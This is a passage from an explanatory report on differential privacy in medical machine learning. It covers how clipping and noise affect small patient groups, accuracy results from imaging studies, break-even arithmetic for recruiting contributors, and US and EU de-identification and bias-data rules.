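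Clipping alone explains only a small part of this loss. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient for the 8s had a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for the common digits. Those long gradients help a model learn a rare digit from few examples, and the researchers' clipping limit of 1 removes most of this extra influence. But when they clipped the gradients without adding noise, the model still recognised 93% of 8s.

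Noise affects a group more when a batch contains few examples of it. In this experiment, a batch of 256 images had two or three 8s. Even if their clipped gradients all pointed the same way, they would add up to a length of only about 2.3, while the noise in that direction would typically be 0.8. A common digit had about 27 images in each batch, so its combined gradient could be more than 30 times as large as the noise.

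The size of a group matters, but so does how difficult its records are for the model, because difficult records produce long gradients. In the same paper, a model trained on wildlife photographs recognised reptiles well with and without privacy, although it had relatively few pictures of them. A large group can also suffer if its records are complicated. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) cites earlier work that linked the unequal harm to groups with longer gradients. The misalignment in its title is a side effect of clipping. When the program shortens only some gradients, their average changes direction and favours the groups with short gradients.

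A lower clipping limit isn't always worse for these groups, since the program also adds less noise. *Privacy at a Price* (2024) found that with a lower limit, the accuracy gap appeared only at stricter privacy budgets. This benefit must end once nearly every gradient exceeds the limit, because lowering it further then shrinks the useful signal as much as the noise.

### Early warnings

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar losses in other tasks. They trained a model to classify gender from 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned faces and 500 of darker-skinned ones, and private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. It also reduced accuracy more for tweets in African-American English, which made up 1,000 of 61,000 training examples in another task. The groups and categories on which the ordinary model was least accurate tended to lose the most accuracy. None of these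 tasks was medical, and the researchers had deliberately created some of the most extreme imbalances.

In *Chasing Your Long Tails*, Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020) trained private models to classify X-rays and to predict deaths from patients' measurements over time. They found that accuracy fell steeply as privacy protection increased, and that large demographic groups in the training data had a disproportionate influence on the predictions. A private model may base its predictions for a small group largely on other people's records. Comparing accuracy between groups can miss this problem if the small group happens to resemble the others in the test data.

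### Medical images: smaller losses than expected

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested private training on the Aachen chest X-rays. They measured performance by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in privacy audits. Here it is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with a finding higher than one without it. The AUROC was 89.71% without privacy, 87.36% at an ε of 7.89 and 83.13% at an ε of 0.29. Of 1,000 such pairs of patients, the model would rank about 103 wrongly without privacy, 126 at the looser privacy budget and 169 at the stricter one.

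At the cut-offs the researchers chose, the model detected 84% of findings without differential privacy and 81% at an ε of 7.89. Lowering ε further mainly increased false alarms. The share of negative cases that the model correctly labelled negative fell from 78% at an ε of 7.89 to 73% at 0.54.

The loss depended on how difficult the diagnosis was and hardly at all on the number of training examples. At an ε of 7.89, AUROC fell by 3.82 percentage points for congestion but only 1.55 points for fluid around the right lung. The two findings had similar numbers of training images (13,096 and 12,334), but congestion was harder to detect even without differential privacy.

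The results for age also show that a small group does not always fare worse. Patients under 30 supplied only 2.8% of the training images, yet the model was most accurate for them. Their accuracy advantage grew from 4.0 points without differential privacy to 7.1 points at an ε of 0.29. The researchers suspect that young patients' X-rays are easier to read because these patients can cooperate better and have fewer other illnesses. The result therefore gives little reason to expect similar accuracy for a small group whose images are hard to read.

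The team also trained a model to detect pancreatic cancer, using 1,625 CT scans, one per patient. At an ε of 8, its AUROC was 99.28%, compared with 99.70% without differential privacy, a difference that chance could explain. At an ε of 0.29, the AUROC fell to 86.84%, and large differences in accuracy appeared between age groups. Accuracy was 9.0 points higher for the youngest quarter of patients than for the other patients, 9.5 points lower for the second-oldest quarter, and only 2.0 points lower for the oldest.

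The effect of age is less regular than the researchers suggest when they conclude that older patients fare worse at very strict privacy budgets. At an ε of 0.54, the model performed better for the oldest quarter than for the other patients. The second-oldest quarter had only 79 patients in the test set, so its 9.5-point difference corresponds to seven or eight people. Age is also hard to separate from illness, because the patients without cancer were younger.

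Neither experiment compared racial groups. The privacy guarantee covered each patient in the CT data but only each image in the X-ray data. The study judged fairness by differences in accuracy, which can hide a change in the type of error. If a private model misses ten more ill patients in a group but raises ten fewer false alarms, its accuracy for that group stays the same. For the CT scans, the researchers also checked missed disease and found broadly the same trends.

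Berrada and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, took a model already trained on 14 million everyday photographs and trained it privately on two American collections of chest X-rays. At an ε of 8, AUROC fell from 89.97% to 89.24% on CheXpert and from 81.14% to 79.53% on MIMIC-CXR. They also compared patients by combinations of age, sex and race, averaging over 20 training runs, and found that the gaps in AUROC were about the same with and without privacy.

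This is the best evidence so far that private training need not widen racial gaps, but it has limits. The difference between the private and ordinary models varied more in small groups, and the researchers warn that a group may need a minimum size to be safe. AUROC also doesn't account for the cut-off a hospital uses. If private training lowered every score in one group by the same amount, the group's AUROC wouldn't change, but the model would miss more of that group's ill patients. The best published models without privacy reached 93.0% and 84.04% on these collections, so a hospital that could use one of them would lose more performance by choosing private training than this comparison shows.

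### Is it negligent to train without differential privacy?

Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023) argue in *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* that it is negligent to train on sensitive data without any differential privacy, because even very large values of ε can protect patients' images from reconstruction with negligible loss of model performance.

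The table shows their results alongside those of the other two studies. AUROC is defined above. The Matthews coefficient is 0% for guessing and 100% for perfect classification, and the Dice score measures how well the area marked by the model overlaps with the real tumour. Because the measures differ, only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Task | Images in the dataset | Measure | No privacy | ε about 8 | ε about 1 |
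|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Aachen | 193,311 | AUROC | 89.7% | 87.4% | 85.0% |
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert | 224,000 | AUROC | 90.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% |
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | 377,000 | AUROC | 81.1% | 79.5% | 76.4% |
| Pancreatic cancer, CT | 1,625 | AUROC | 99.7% | 99.3% | 95.6% |
| 165 categories of CT, MRI and ultrasound | 1.3 million | Matthews | 71.8% | 68.8% | 65.0% |
| Skin lesions | 10,000 | Matthews | 51.7% | 37.5% | 15.6% |
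| Outlining liver tumours, CT | 131 | Dice | 28.4% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

At an ε of 8, the losses in performance for skin lesions and liver tumours are substantial. The liver model still outlined the liver itself fairly well, with a Dice score of 74.7% compared with 91.6% without privacy, but it almost stopped finding tumours, which occupy a tiny part of each scan. These losses disappeared only when Ziller and colleagues raised ε to a billion, a level at which the formal guarantee does not rule out a worst-case attacker succeeding every time.

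The argument for such an enormous ε therefore rests on an experiment. The researchers tried one of the strongest realistic attacks, in which a participant tampers with the model during training so that the gradients reveal the images. It reconstructed every image when they added no noise and none when they added even a little. The attack is a serious threat in a federated project with a dishonest partner, but a hospital that trains a model alone and never shares its gradients isn't exposed to it. A better attack could also succeed where this one failed, and the guarantee at an ε of a billion is too weak to rule that out.

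Ziller and colleagues think membership inference matters little in practice, because the attacker must already have the patient's record. Knolle and colleagues' immunotherapy example is a good answer to this, since an attacker who has only a patient's blood tests could use membership inference to learn of a cancer diagnosis. An ε of a billion offers no formal protection against such an attack.

The evidence does support a narrower duty. When several institutions train a model together and can interfere with its training, they need a good reason to leave out a small amount of noise, because it barely affects the model's performance and stops a known attack. The evidence doesn't show that a hospital is negligent if it trains a skin-lesion model in-house without noise, audits each patient's exposure and controls who can use the model. Reasonable care also extends to the patients who will be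 diagnosed, and the skin-lesion model lost more than a quarter of its score when trained with noise at an ε of 8. A hospital that chooses an enormous ε should say that it tested the model against reconstruction, and shouldn't advertise a mathematical guarantee.

### Few medical studies check fairness

*Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 74 studies and found only five that examined fairness. Tayebi Arasteh led three of those five and is also the review's corresponding author, so the evidence comes from a small circle of researchers. Most evaluations looked at one characteristic at a time, which could hide a problem that affects, for example, only older women.

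The review confirms that results for chest X-rays do not carry over to all medical data. In one study of skin photographs, accuracy fell from 69.1% without differential privacy to 61.2% at an ε of 10 and 43% at an ε of 3. In a study that detected neurological disorders from speech, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 88.3% at an ε of 0.9, and the loss was disproportionately large for some age groups. Another study tested private chest X-ray models at hospitals that had not supplied the training data. They performed nearly the same as models trained without differential privacy, so the loss measured at the hospital that supplied the data may overstate the loss elsewhere.

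### Equal accuracy and equal exposure can conflict

Developers can try to correct unequal accuracy losses by giving each group its own clipping limit. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) proposes this method, which adjusts how much a group's records contribute according to how badly clipping distorts that group's gradients, so that privacy reduces every group's accuracy by about the same amount.

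Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, also use separate limits, but to make groups equally safe from membership inference. They found that groups with more influence on training were also more exposed, so they lowered the limit for those groups. On handwritten digits, they measured how much better than guessing an attacker did for each digit. The difference between the most and least exposed digits was 4.9 percentage points without private training, 3.5 with ordinary private training and 2.9 with their method. Accuracy fell from 95.9% to 94.5% and then to 92.6%. On two datasets of tabular records, the method reduced the difference with almost no loss of accuracy.

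The two methods can conflict. A group with unusual records may need more influence for the model to learn its patterns, but that influence also makes its members easier to detect. The 2025 paper reports that its method did not worsen differences in accuracy between groups. None of its datasets was medical, however, so a hospital would have to check both privacy and accuracy for each group on its own data.

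The same experiments give another reason to audit records individually. Pooled audits suggested that ordinary private training slightly increased the difference in exposure between digits, from 2.5 to 2.6 points, but the record-by-record audit showed that it had reduced the difference.

### What fairness methods do to privacy

Some developers try to make a model fairer by giving more weight to certain records, altering the data or adjusting the predictions afterwards. Earlier research had suggested that forcing a model to treat groups equally could increase the privacy risk for some of them. Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) tested this more widely in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, applying five fairness methods to tabular data about loans, criminal records, law students and other subjects. One dataset, from the American medical spending survey MEPS, covered 15,830 people.

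No method consistently increased or reduced exposure. A method that made one type of model safer could do little to protect another, and the smallest groups generally remained the most exposed. The fairness methods changed overall accuracy by only one to three percentage points, but they changed accuracy for individual groups by up to 33 points. A developer who checks only overall accuracy could miss almost all of these group-level changes.

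Adding differential privacy usually made the attacks little better than guessing, but it greatly reduced accuracy for some groups, which the researchers defined by race and by the correct answer. In the medical survey, private training reduced the accuracy of one type of model by 33 points for white people and 25 points for others when the correct answer was the one the researchers call favourable. Accuracy rose slightly for both racial groups when the other answer was correct. The noisy model had probably begun to give nearly everyone the same answer.

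Differences between groups often shrank after training with differential privacy, but mainly because accuracy fell across groups. A board that only limits the gap between groups could therefore approve a model that is equally poor for everyone. The board also needs to see each group's error rate.

Weighting or copying the records of a small group can also invalidate the privacy calculation. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that the standard guarantee assumes each record counts once. If a developer copies a patient's record five times, the patient has five chances to influence the model, and the stated ε is too low unless the developer recalculates it.

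### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the number of examples in the smallest group. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov gave their model 500 images of the rare digit. The under-30s were also a small share of the Aachen dataset, but they supplied 4,279 training images. A board should therefore ask for the number of patients in each group as well as the group's percentage of the dataset.

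Models that have already learned from other data need less information from patients' records. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues first trained their X-ray model on 210,652 American chest X-rays and found that this pretraining seemed mainly to help underrepresented groups. Berrada and colleagues pretrained on everyday photographs, which also worked well, so a hospital doesn't necessarily need public medical data. Pretraining is only part of the explanation, though. Some of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's models were pretrained too, and the CT model did well at an ε of 8 without pretraining. The privacy guarantee doesn't cover the people in the pretraining data.

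The privacy budget also matters, but a stricter budget does not always widen the gap between groups. *Privacy at a Price* found that the effect of differential privacy on fairness can change direction. Moderate noise may harm a small group first, and heavier noise may then harm the other groups too. Two studies that each test a single ε could therefore reach opposite conclusions about similar data.

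Studies may use the same name for different fairness measures. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues define "statistical parity difference" as a difference in the share of correct predictions, while Mohammadi and colleagues define it as a difference in the share of positive predictions. A model that flagged heart disease equally often in 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds would look perfectly fair by the second definition, although it would be wrong about many of them. A board should therefore ask which formula a study used.

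### Deciding whether to release a private model

The hospital should first choose the unit that ε protects, such as a record or a patient. If patients have several records, it should choose the patient. The developer can then keep one record per patient, or add up each patient's gradients within a batch and clip the total. Both options limit the influence of people with many records, who are often chronically ill, so the hospital should include them as a group in its checks.

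The developer should then train one model without differential privacy and several with it, at privacy budgets such as ε = 8, 3 and 1. The non-private model is only for comparison and should stay inside the hospital. Trying many settings on patients' records also uses up some of the privacy budget, because the final choice depends on those records. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not include this privacy loss in their ε, as they acknowledge. A developer can avoid most of it by choosing the settings on public data.

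For each privacy budget, the report should give every group's missed-disease and false-alarm rates and the number of patients used to calculate each rate. The most informative comparison is between the ordinary and private models' results on the same ill patients.

| | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients in the test | 8,000 | 400 |
| Missed without privacy | 1,280 (16%) | 80 (20%) |
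| Missed with privacy | 1,440 (18%) | 96 (24%) |
| Increase | 2.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 95% interval for the increase | 1.3 to 2.7 points | 0.8 to 7.2 points |

The interval extends on each side of the measured increase by roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where d is the share of ill patients about whom the models disagree and n is the number of ill patients in the group. It covers only the luck of which patients are in the test. Training has its own randomness, so the developer should repeat it several times and report how much each group's results vary.

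The board should set two limits for every group before seeing any results. One is the highest acceptable rate of missed disease, based on how well patients would do without the model. The other is the largest increase in that rate the board will accept in return for privacy. No study can supply these numbers, because they depend on how dangerous a missed diagnosis is and how much harm exposing patients' data would do.

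If the board in this example accepts an increase of up to five points, the large group passes. The small group's measured increase is also below five points, but its interval reaches 7.2, so the test hasn't ruled out an increase above the limit. If the true increase is four points, the hospital would need about 4,200 ill patients from the small group to show that the increase is below five. Few hospitals have that many, so several may have to pool their test results.

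If the model fails the check for a group, the developer can try better pretraining, collect more of that group's records or use a larger ε. The hospital can also keep the model on its own servers and let approved users submit cases to it. This makes some attacks harder without adding noise, but it doesn't rule out membership inference.

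## Calculating whether extra contributors make up for the added noise

Promising stronger privacy protection may persuade more people in a small group to share their records. Whether the additional records make up for the extra noise depends on how many people join and who they are. The example below uses invented figures for a disease rate instead of a trained model, because the arithmetic is easiest to follow for a single published number.

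### A worked example with two groups

A hospital wants to publish how common a disease is in two groups of patients. It has records from 10,000 people in the large group and 200 in the small one, and the true rate is 10% in both. The contributors are a random sample of the patients the hospital will see in future.

Chance already causes some error before the hospital adds any noise, because 200 patients rarely include exactly 20 who are ill. The variance of this sampling error is p(1−p)/n, where p is the rate and n is the number of people in the group.

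The amount of noise depends on how far one person can move the result. Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy*, work this out for the share of smokers in a database whose size is public. If someone swaps one record for another, the number of smokers changes by at most one and the share by at most 1/n. The hospital can therefore protect each record by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, with a scale of 1/(nε). The variance of such noise is twice the square of its scale, so the total variance is

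$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{2}{(n\varepsilon)^2}$$

Each patient belongs to only one group, so publishing both rates uses a single privacy budget of ε. The typical error, in percentage points, is the square root of the variance.

| Typical error | Large group (10,000) | Small group (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling only | 0.30 | 2.12 |
| Noise only, ε = 1 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Noise only, ε = 0.1 | 0.14 | 7.07 |
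| Both, ε = 1 | 0.30 | 2.24 |
| Both, ε = 0.1 | 0.33 | 7.38 |

At an ε of 0.1, the large group's estimate is still good, but the small group's is nearly useless because errors of seven percentage points are common and the rate is only 10%.

To find how many people would restore the accuracy the hospital had without noise, call the new number m and set the two variances equal:

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{m}+\frac{2}{(m\varepsilon)^2}=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

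Multiplying by m² turns this into a quadratic equation, whose positive solution is

$$m=\frac{n}{2}\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{8}{p(1-p)\,n\,\varepsilon^2}}\right)$$

For the small group at ε = 1, the fraction under the root is 8/18, or 0.444. Adding 1 gives 1.444, and the square root of that is 1.202. Adding 1 again and multiplying by 100 gives about 220 people.

| People needed to break even | Large group | Small group |
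|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 10,022 (0.2% more) | 220 (10% more) |
| ε = 0.1 | 11,872 (19% more) | 774 (nearly four times as many) |

At ε = 1, both groups need roughly 20 extra people to make up for the noise. That is a tiny increase for the large group but a 10% increase for the small one. In the invented trial of two consent letters, describing the protection raised the small group's signatures from 200 to 220, which would be just about enough to offset the noise at ε = 1 but far too few at ε = 0.1.

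The small group may not have 774 members. If the 200 contributors are half of all its patients, the hospital can at most double their number, which makes up for the noise only if ε is about 0.24 or higher. The example also gives both groups the same ε, but Gary Howarth of NIST warns that small groups tend to stand out more and may need more noise. If the hospital chose an ε of 0.5 for the small group, it would need 267 people instead of 220.

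### When the people who stay out are different

So far we have assumed that new contributors resemble everyone else. Suppose instead that the 60% of each group who join have a disease rate of 8%, while the 40% who stay out have a rate of 13%. The true rate is still 10% (0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 13%), but the estimate centres on 8%. Recruiting more people in the same proportions brings the estimate closer to 8%, so it remains two percentage points too low on average, however large the group is.

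Ligett and Roth (2012) note in *Take it or Leave it* that people with an embarrassing condition may be less likely to answer a survey that could reveal it. Payment doesn't necessarily help, because it favours those who care more about the money than about the risk. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) adds that a fixed price buys data only from people who value their privacy at less than that price. A single ε for everyone probably selects people in a similar way, at least among those who consider it.

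Bias and noise can be compared by adding the squared bias to the variance and taking the square root. If the 10,000 and 200 contributors are the 60% who join anyway, the other 40% are 6,667 and 133 reluctant people, respectively.

| Typical error, including bias | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| No noise, no reluctant people join | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| ε = 1, half of the reluctant join | 0.8 | 2.0 |
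| ε = 0.1, half of the reluctant join | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| ε = 0.1, everyone joins | 0.2 | 4.5 |

At ε = 1, both groups gain if privacy protection persuades half of their reluctant members to join. The small group would break even with five of its 133 reluctant members, compared with 20 recruits when there was no bias to correct. At ε = 0.1, the large group needs about ten of its 6,667 reluctant members to break even. The small group can't break even, because the noise outweighs the benefit even if every member joins.

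If b₀ is the bias before the change and b₁ the bias after it, stronger protection is worth its noise roughly when

$$b_0^2-b_1^2>\frac{2}{(m\varepsilon)^2}$$

This comparison leaves out the benefit of a larger sample, so it slightly understates the case for protection. The left side is large when reluctant people differ a lot from willing ones and the protection persuades them to contribute. The right side is small when the group is large or ε is moderate. Protection aimed at reluctant people therefore helps most in large groups with a serious consent bias. In small groups, it helps only if the hospital chooses settings much less strict than the strictest available.

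New contributors can increase the bias if they are unrepresentative of their group. Suppose half of the small group's reluctant members join, but everyone who joins is healthy because those with the disease still don't trust the promise. The dataset grows from 200 records to 267 but still contains 16 cases, so the measured rate falls to 6% and the bias doubles to four percentage points.

The hospital doesn't know the 13% rate, so it has to repeat the calculation with a registry's rate or a range of plausible values. If stronger protection is worthwhile only when the missing people are three times as likely to be ill as the rest, the board should ask for some evidence that they are.

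### What carries over to a trained network

In private training, the program adds noise to the average of all the clipped gradients, so a small group has no separate noise of its own. The rough formula for ε that Berrada and colleagues give still allows a comparison with the worked example. If C is the clipping limit, T the number of training steps and N the total number of people, the noise in each averaged gradient is about C√T/(εN) in any one direction. A small group of n people can contribute at most Cn/N to that average. Dividing one by the other gives

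$$\frac{Cn/N}{C\sqrt{T}/(\varepsilon N)}=\frac{n\varepsilon}{\sqrt{T}}$$

The total N cancels out, so the small group's signal-to-noise ratio depends on n times ε, as in the worked example. If ε is halved, the group needs twice as many members to keep the same ratio. New recruits from the large group reduce the noise, but they reduce the small group's share of the average just as much. They help the small group only by helping the model learn patterns that both groups share.

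That calculation assumes that noise keeps falling as the dataset grows. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, found that this happens only if computing power grows too. With a fixed amount of computing, extra data reduced noise less and less, until the effect was negligible. Past that point, recruits from the large group may dilute the small group's share without making training any less noisy. A hospital that expects many new contributors should therefore plan for larger training batches, which take more computing power.

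The same study found that the best size for a private model was typically at least ten times smaller than for an ordinary one. More contributors allow a larger model, but the study estimated that training a model with a billion adjustable numbers well could take data from a billion people at an ε of about 10. This estimate comes from language models trained from scratch on general text, so a hospital that adapts an already trained model to a medical task should need data from far fewer people.

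The break-even figures don't carry over. Measured losses at an ε of about 8 range from slight for chest X-rays to severe for skin lesions, and a formula based only on group size would not predict that range. A developer can estimate the trade-off between extra records and added noise directly by training private models on half, three-quarters and all of the small group's records and measuring how quickly missed disease falls. If it barely falls between three-quarters and all, another 10% of records is unlikely to make up for a stricter ε.

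Consent bias also affects models, but its effect depends on the data available to them. A model trained without the people who decline to take part may still detect disease in them if they are sicker in ways that show up in their blood tests. But if nothing in the record explains their higher rate of disease, the model will underestimate their risk, however many willing people it is trained on.

### Models of how people choose

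The worked example takes the number of contributors as given. Economists and computer scientists have also modelled the decision to contribute, usually by assuming that each person weighs a benefit against a privacy harm that grows with ε. In *Prospect Theoretic Analysis of Privacy-Preserving Mechanism* (2019), for example, a data collector sets ε and people then decide whether to join. In this model, weaker protection never brings in more people, because people are assumed to know ε and respond to it. Surveys give little support for that assumption.

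Hsu and colleagues calculate how much a rational person would charge to join a study. If E is the harm she expects from the study even without taking part, joining can multiply it by at most e^ε, so she should want (e^ε − 1)E in compensation. This amount is small when privacy protection is strong. In their example about film ratings, a private study with 20,000 people costs about $40 in compensation, while an ordinary study with 115 people costs about $575 because each participant faces a small chance of a $2,500 loss.

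The result is clever but depends on counting only payments for privacy risk. Spending even one dollar per person on recruitment would make the private study about 30 times as expensive as the ordinary one. The researchers also call their estimate of the ordinary study's cost very crude. Their health example came out differently, because smokers who feared a $1,274 rise in their insurance premiums, and saw a 20% chance of it happening anyway, would have wanted more compensation than a $30,000 budget allowed.

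Most hospitals don't pay patients for records, so the benefit to patients has to come from the research. Chessa, Grossklags and Loiseau (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Study on Non-Monetary Incentives in Data Analytics Projects*, assume that everyone benefits from an accurate result, including those who gave nothing. Each person chooses how much noise to add to their data. As more people join, each has less reason to be precise, so accuracy improves more slowly than it would if everyone's precision stayed the same. In one version of the model, doubling a large number of participants cuts the variance by about 21% instead of half. Setting a minimum precision improved accuracy by up to 20–40% in simulations, and people still took part.

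*Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (Bassily, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that only members benefit. This assumption suits a consortium of hospitals better than a model that will serve every patient. This paper too finds that people who choose their own noise levels add too much, since each bears the full loss of her own privacy but shares the benefit of accuracy with the other members. In an example with three people, the pooled estimate has a variance of 1.48, worse than the 1.00 each would get from her own data alone.

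The proposed remedy is for a central body to set one ε and let people choose whether to join. With many participants, the total cost is then within a constant factor of the lowest possible, though the constant can be large. If the most worried person minds a loss of privacy eight times as much as the least worried, the total cost is guaranteed only to be at most four times the lowest possible.

One of their examples shows how a board could lose a contributor by choosing ε for the average patient. Four people have a privacy cost of 0.1 and a fifth has a cost of 0.4. The best ε for the group is 1.71, but at that level the fifth person does better by leaving. By the same formula, lowering ε to 1.6 would keep her and raise the variance only from 0.34 to 0.36.

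These results need some care when applied to a hospital. The model uses local differential privacy, in which each person adds noise before sharing. For the group of 200 at ε = 1, the typical error from noise would be 10 points instead of 0.7. The model also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's privacy cost, and it covers only a single average. The researchers leave repeated averaging, as in training a network, to future work.

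A hospital could offer each patient a different level of protection. In *Privacy-Aware Sequential Learning* (2025), everyone joins if offered a level they accept, but the collector needs more reports when the average protection is stronger. *Optimal Data Acquisition with Privacy-Aware Agents* (2022) finds that the most accurate scheme gives equal weight to the people least worried about privacy and less weight to each of the others the stricter their demands. If privacy concerns are concentrated in one ethnic group, that scheme would give its members less influence on the result, which defeats the purpose of recruiting them. The scheme also requires the collector to know how much each person values privacy. *Optimal and Differentially Private Data Acquisition* (2022) drops that assumption and lets people misstate how much they value it, though they can't falsify their data.

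The hardest case is when reluctance depends on the sensitive fact itself, as with the 8% and 13% above. Bassily and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that a person's privacy cost is unrelated to her data. Ligett and Roth cite an earlier proof by Ghosh and Roth that, if privacy costs can be linked to data in any way, no scheme that asks people to name their price can guarantee a useful estimate while leaving no participant worse off. Ligett and Roth instead approach people at random and make each a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A hospital can similarly invite a random sample of patients in person, without paying them, instead of waiting for volunteers, though refusals could still bias the result.

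## Deciding which details to remove, blur or replace before sharing

Differential privacy in training limits what users of the finished model can learn, but not what people who receive the records themselves can learn. Before sharing a dataset, an institution therefore deletes fields, merges categories, hides small counts or replaces real records with artificial ones. All of these changes lose information, and the loss is often greatest for small groups.

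### De-identification rules in the United States and Europe

Rijo (2026) says in *Explaining de-identification* that the point of de-identification is "legal rather than technical", because the law regulates data that identify a person. An institution that meets the legal standard can share data more freely, even if some risk remains.

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, allows two ways to de-identify data. Under the "safe harbor" method, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, record numbers and every part of a date except the year. It puts everyone aged 90 or over in one category, and it may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code only if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. It must also know of no way to identify someone from what is left. Under the other method, expert determination, a specialist in statistics assesses the data and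 certifies in writing that the risk of identification is very small.

Safe harbor lets the hospital keep race, ethnicity and sex, so developers can still compare those groups. But they can't check how well a model works for people in their late nineties or in one sparsely populated district. An expert can tailor the edits to the purpose, for instance by keeping exact ages and blurring locations more. American law also allows a middle option, the limited data set, which keeps dates and full postcodes. The recipient may use it only for certain purposes, such as research, and must sign an agreement not to identify anyone.

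European law has no such list. The GDPR applies until data are anonymous. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted draft guidance on what counts as anonymous, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under this guidance, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation but not for another. A summary by the law firm Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), explains that anonymity depends on who holds the data and what they can realistically do with them. A hospital that replaces names with codes and keeps the key still holds personal data, but a university that receives the coded records without the key may not be holding personal data if it has no realistic way to identify anyone.

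Another law firm's summary, McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*, lists the three criteria for judging a dataset. It must be impossible to single out one person through any combination of details, link the data to another dataset about the same person, or infer anything specific and meaningful about a person. The EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026, so the final guidelines may differ.

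### Merging and deleting rare combinations

Members of small groups are more likely to have a unique combination of details. Suppose a hospital wants to share 100,000 records that give each patient's ethnicity, sex, age in ten bands and home district out of 50. One ethnic group has 60,000 patients and another has 1,000. Sex, age and district together make 1,000 combinations. If patients are evenly spread, each combination contains about 60 people from the large group but only one from the small group. The chance that a given patient shares a combination with nobody else in the same ethnic group is roughly

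$$e^{-n/k}$$

where n is the size of the group and k the number of combinations. For the small group this is 37%, and for the large group it is practically zero.

A common remedy, k-anonymity, requires each combination of details to appear in the records of a minimum number of patients. If the minimum is ten, the hospital can delete records with rarer combinations or make the details less specific. The table shows what happens to the 1,000 patients in the small group.

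| Details the hospital keeps | Patients with a unique combination | Patients deleted under a minimum of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50 districts, 10 age bands | 368 | 1,000 |
| 5 districts, 10 age bands | 0 | about 330 |
| 5 districts, 5 age bands | 0 | about 2 |

When the data is most detailed, the rule deletes every record from the small group and almost none from the large one. Using larger districts and wider age ranges keeps nearly all of the small group's records. In reality, people from the same group often live near each other, so the rule would mainly delete the records of members who live elsewhere.

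Merging the small group into "other" would also make its members harder to single out, but nobody could then measure how well a model works for them. Similarly, according to Askari and Golnari, the race labels for CheXpert, Stanford's public collection of chest X-rays, include Hispanic patients in the racial groups, so researchers can't use the labels to check whether a model misses more disease in Hispanic patients.

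Even when ten people share each combination of details, the data may reveal a diagnosis. If all ten in a group have HIV, anyone who knows that a neighbour is among them learns his diagnosis without working out which record is his.

### Suppressing small counts

Institutions also hide small counts in the tables they publish. The US agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance for older people, tells researchers who use its data not to publish any count from 1 to 10. A hospital could apply the same rule to an audit of a diagnostic model.

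| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 8,000 | 400 | 45 | 8,445 |
| Missed by the model | 1,280 | 80 | 9 | 1,369 |
| Share missed | 16% | 20% | 20% | 16.2% |

The hospital has to hide the 9. But a reader can recover it by subtracting 1,280 and 80 from the total, so the hospital must also hide another number, such as the 80. The published table then contains no error rate for either of the groups that fare worse. A reader who knows that group C's hidden count is between 1 and 10 can only tell that the model misses between 2% and 22% of that group's ill patients.

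Hospitals can publish more if they pool their results before suppressing small counts. Five hospitals with figures like these would together have 45 missed patients out of 225 in group C, which they could publish. If each hospital hid its own 9 first, whoever combined the tables couldn't calculate the total. Hospitals planning a joint audit should therefore agree on who may see the exact counts, and apply the suppression rule only to the combined table.

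### The conflict over race and ethnicity

Recording patients' ethnicity makes their records easier to single out, gives hackers one more sensitive fact, and could help someone discriminate against them. But without this information, a hospital can't tell whether a model fails one ethnic group more than another.

*Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data*, the British version of a rule in the EU's GDPR, bans processing health data, genetic data and data that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. A hospital therefore needs a legal ground for adding ethnicity to a dataset as well as one for the medical records. Age and sex are not on the article's list.

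The EU's AI Act of 2024 created such a ground. Its Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk AI systems, a class that includes many medical devices, process sensitive data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers are the companies or institutions that develop a system or put it on the market. That article no longer exists. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted it and moved its content to a new Article 4a. According to the IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, from an association of privacy professionals, the change took effect on 27 July 2026. Article 4a sets six conditions:

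- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for the purpose.
- The provider limits re-use of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names and other direct identifiers with codes.
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
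- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider records why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

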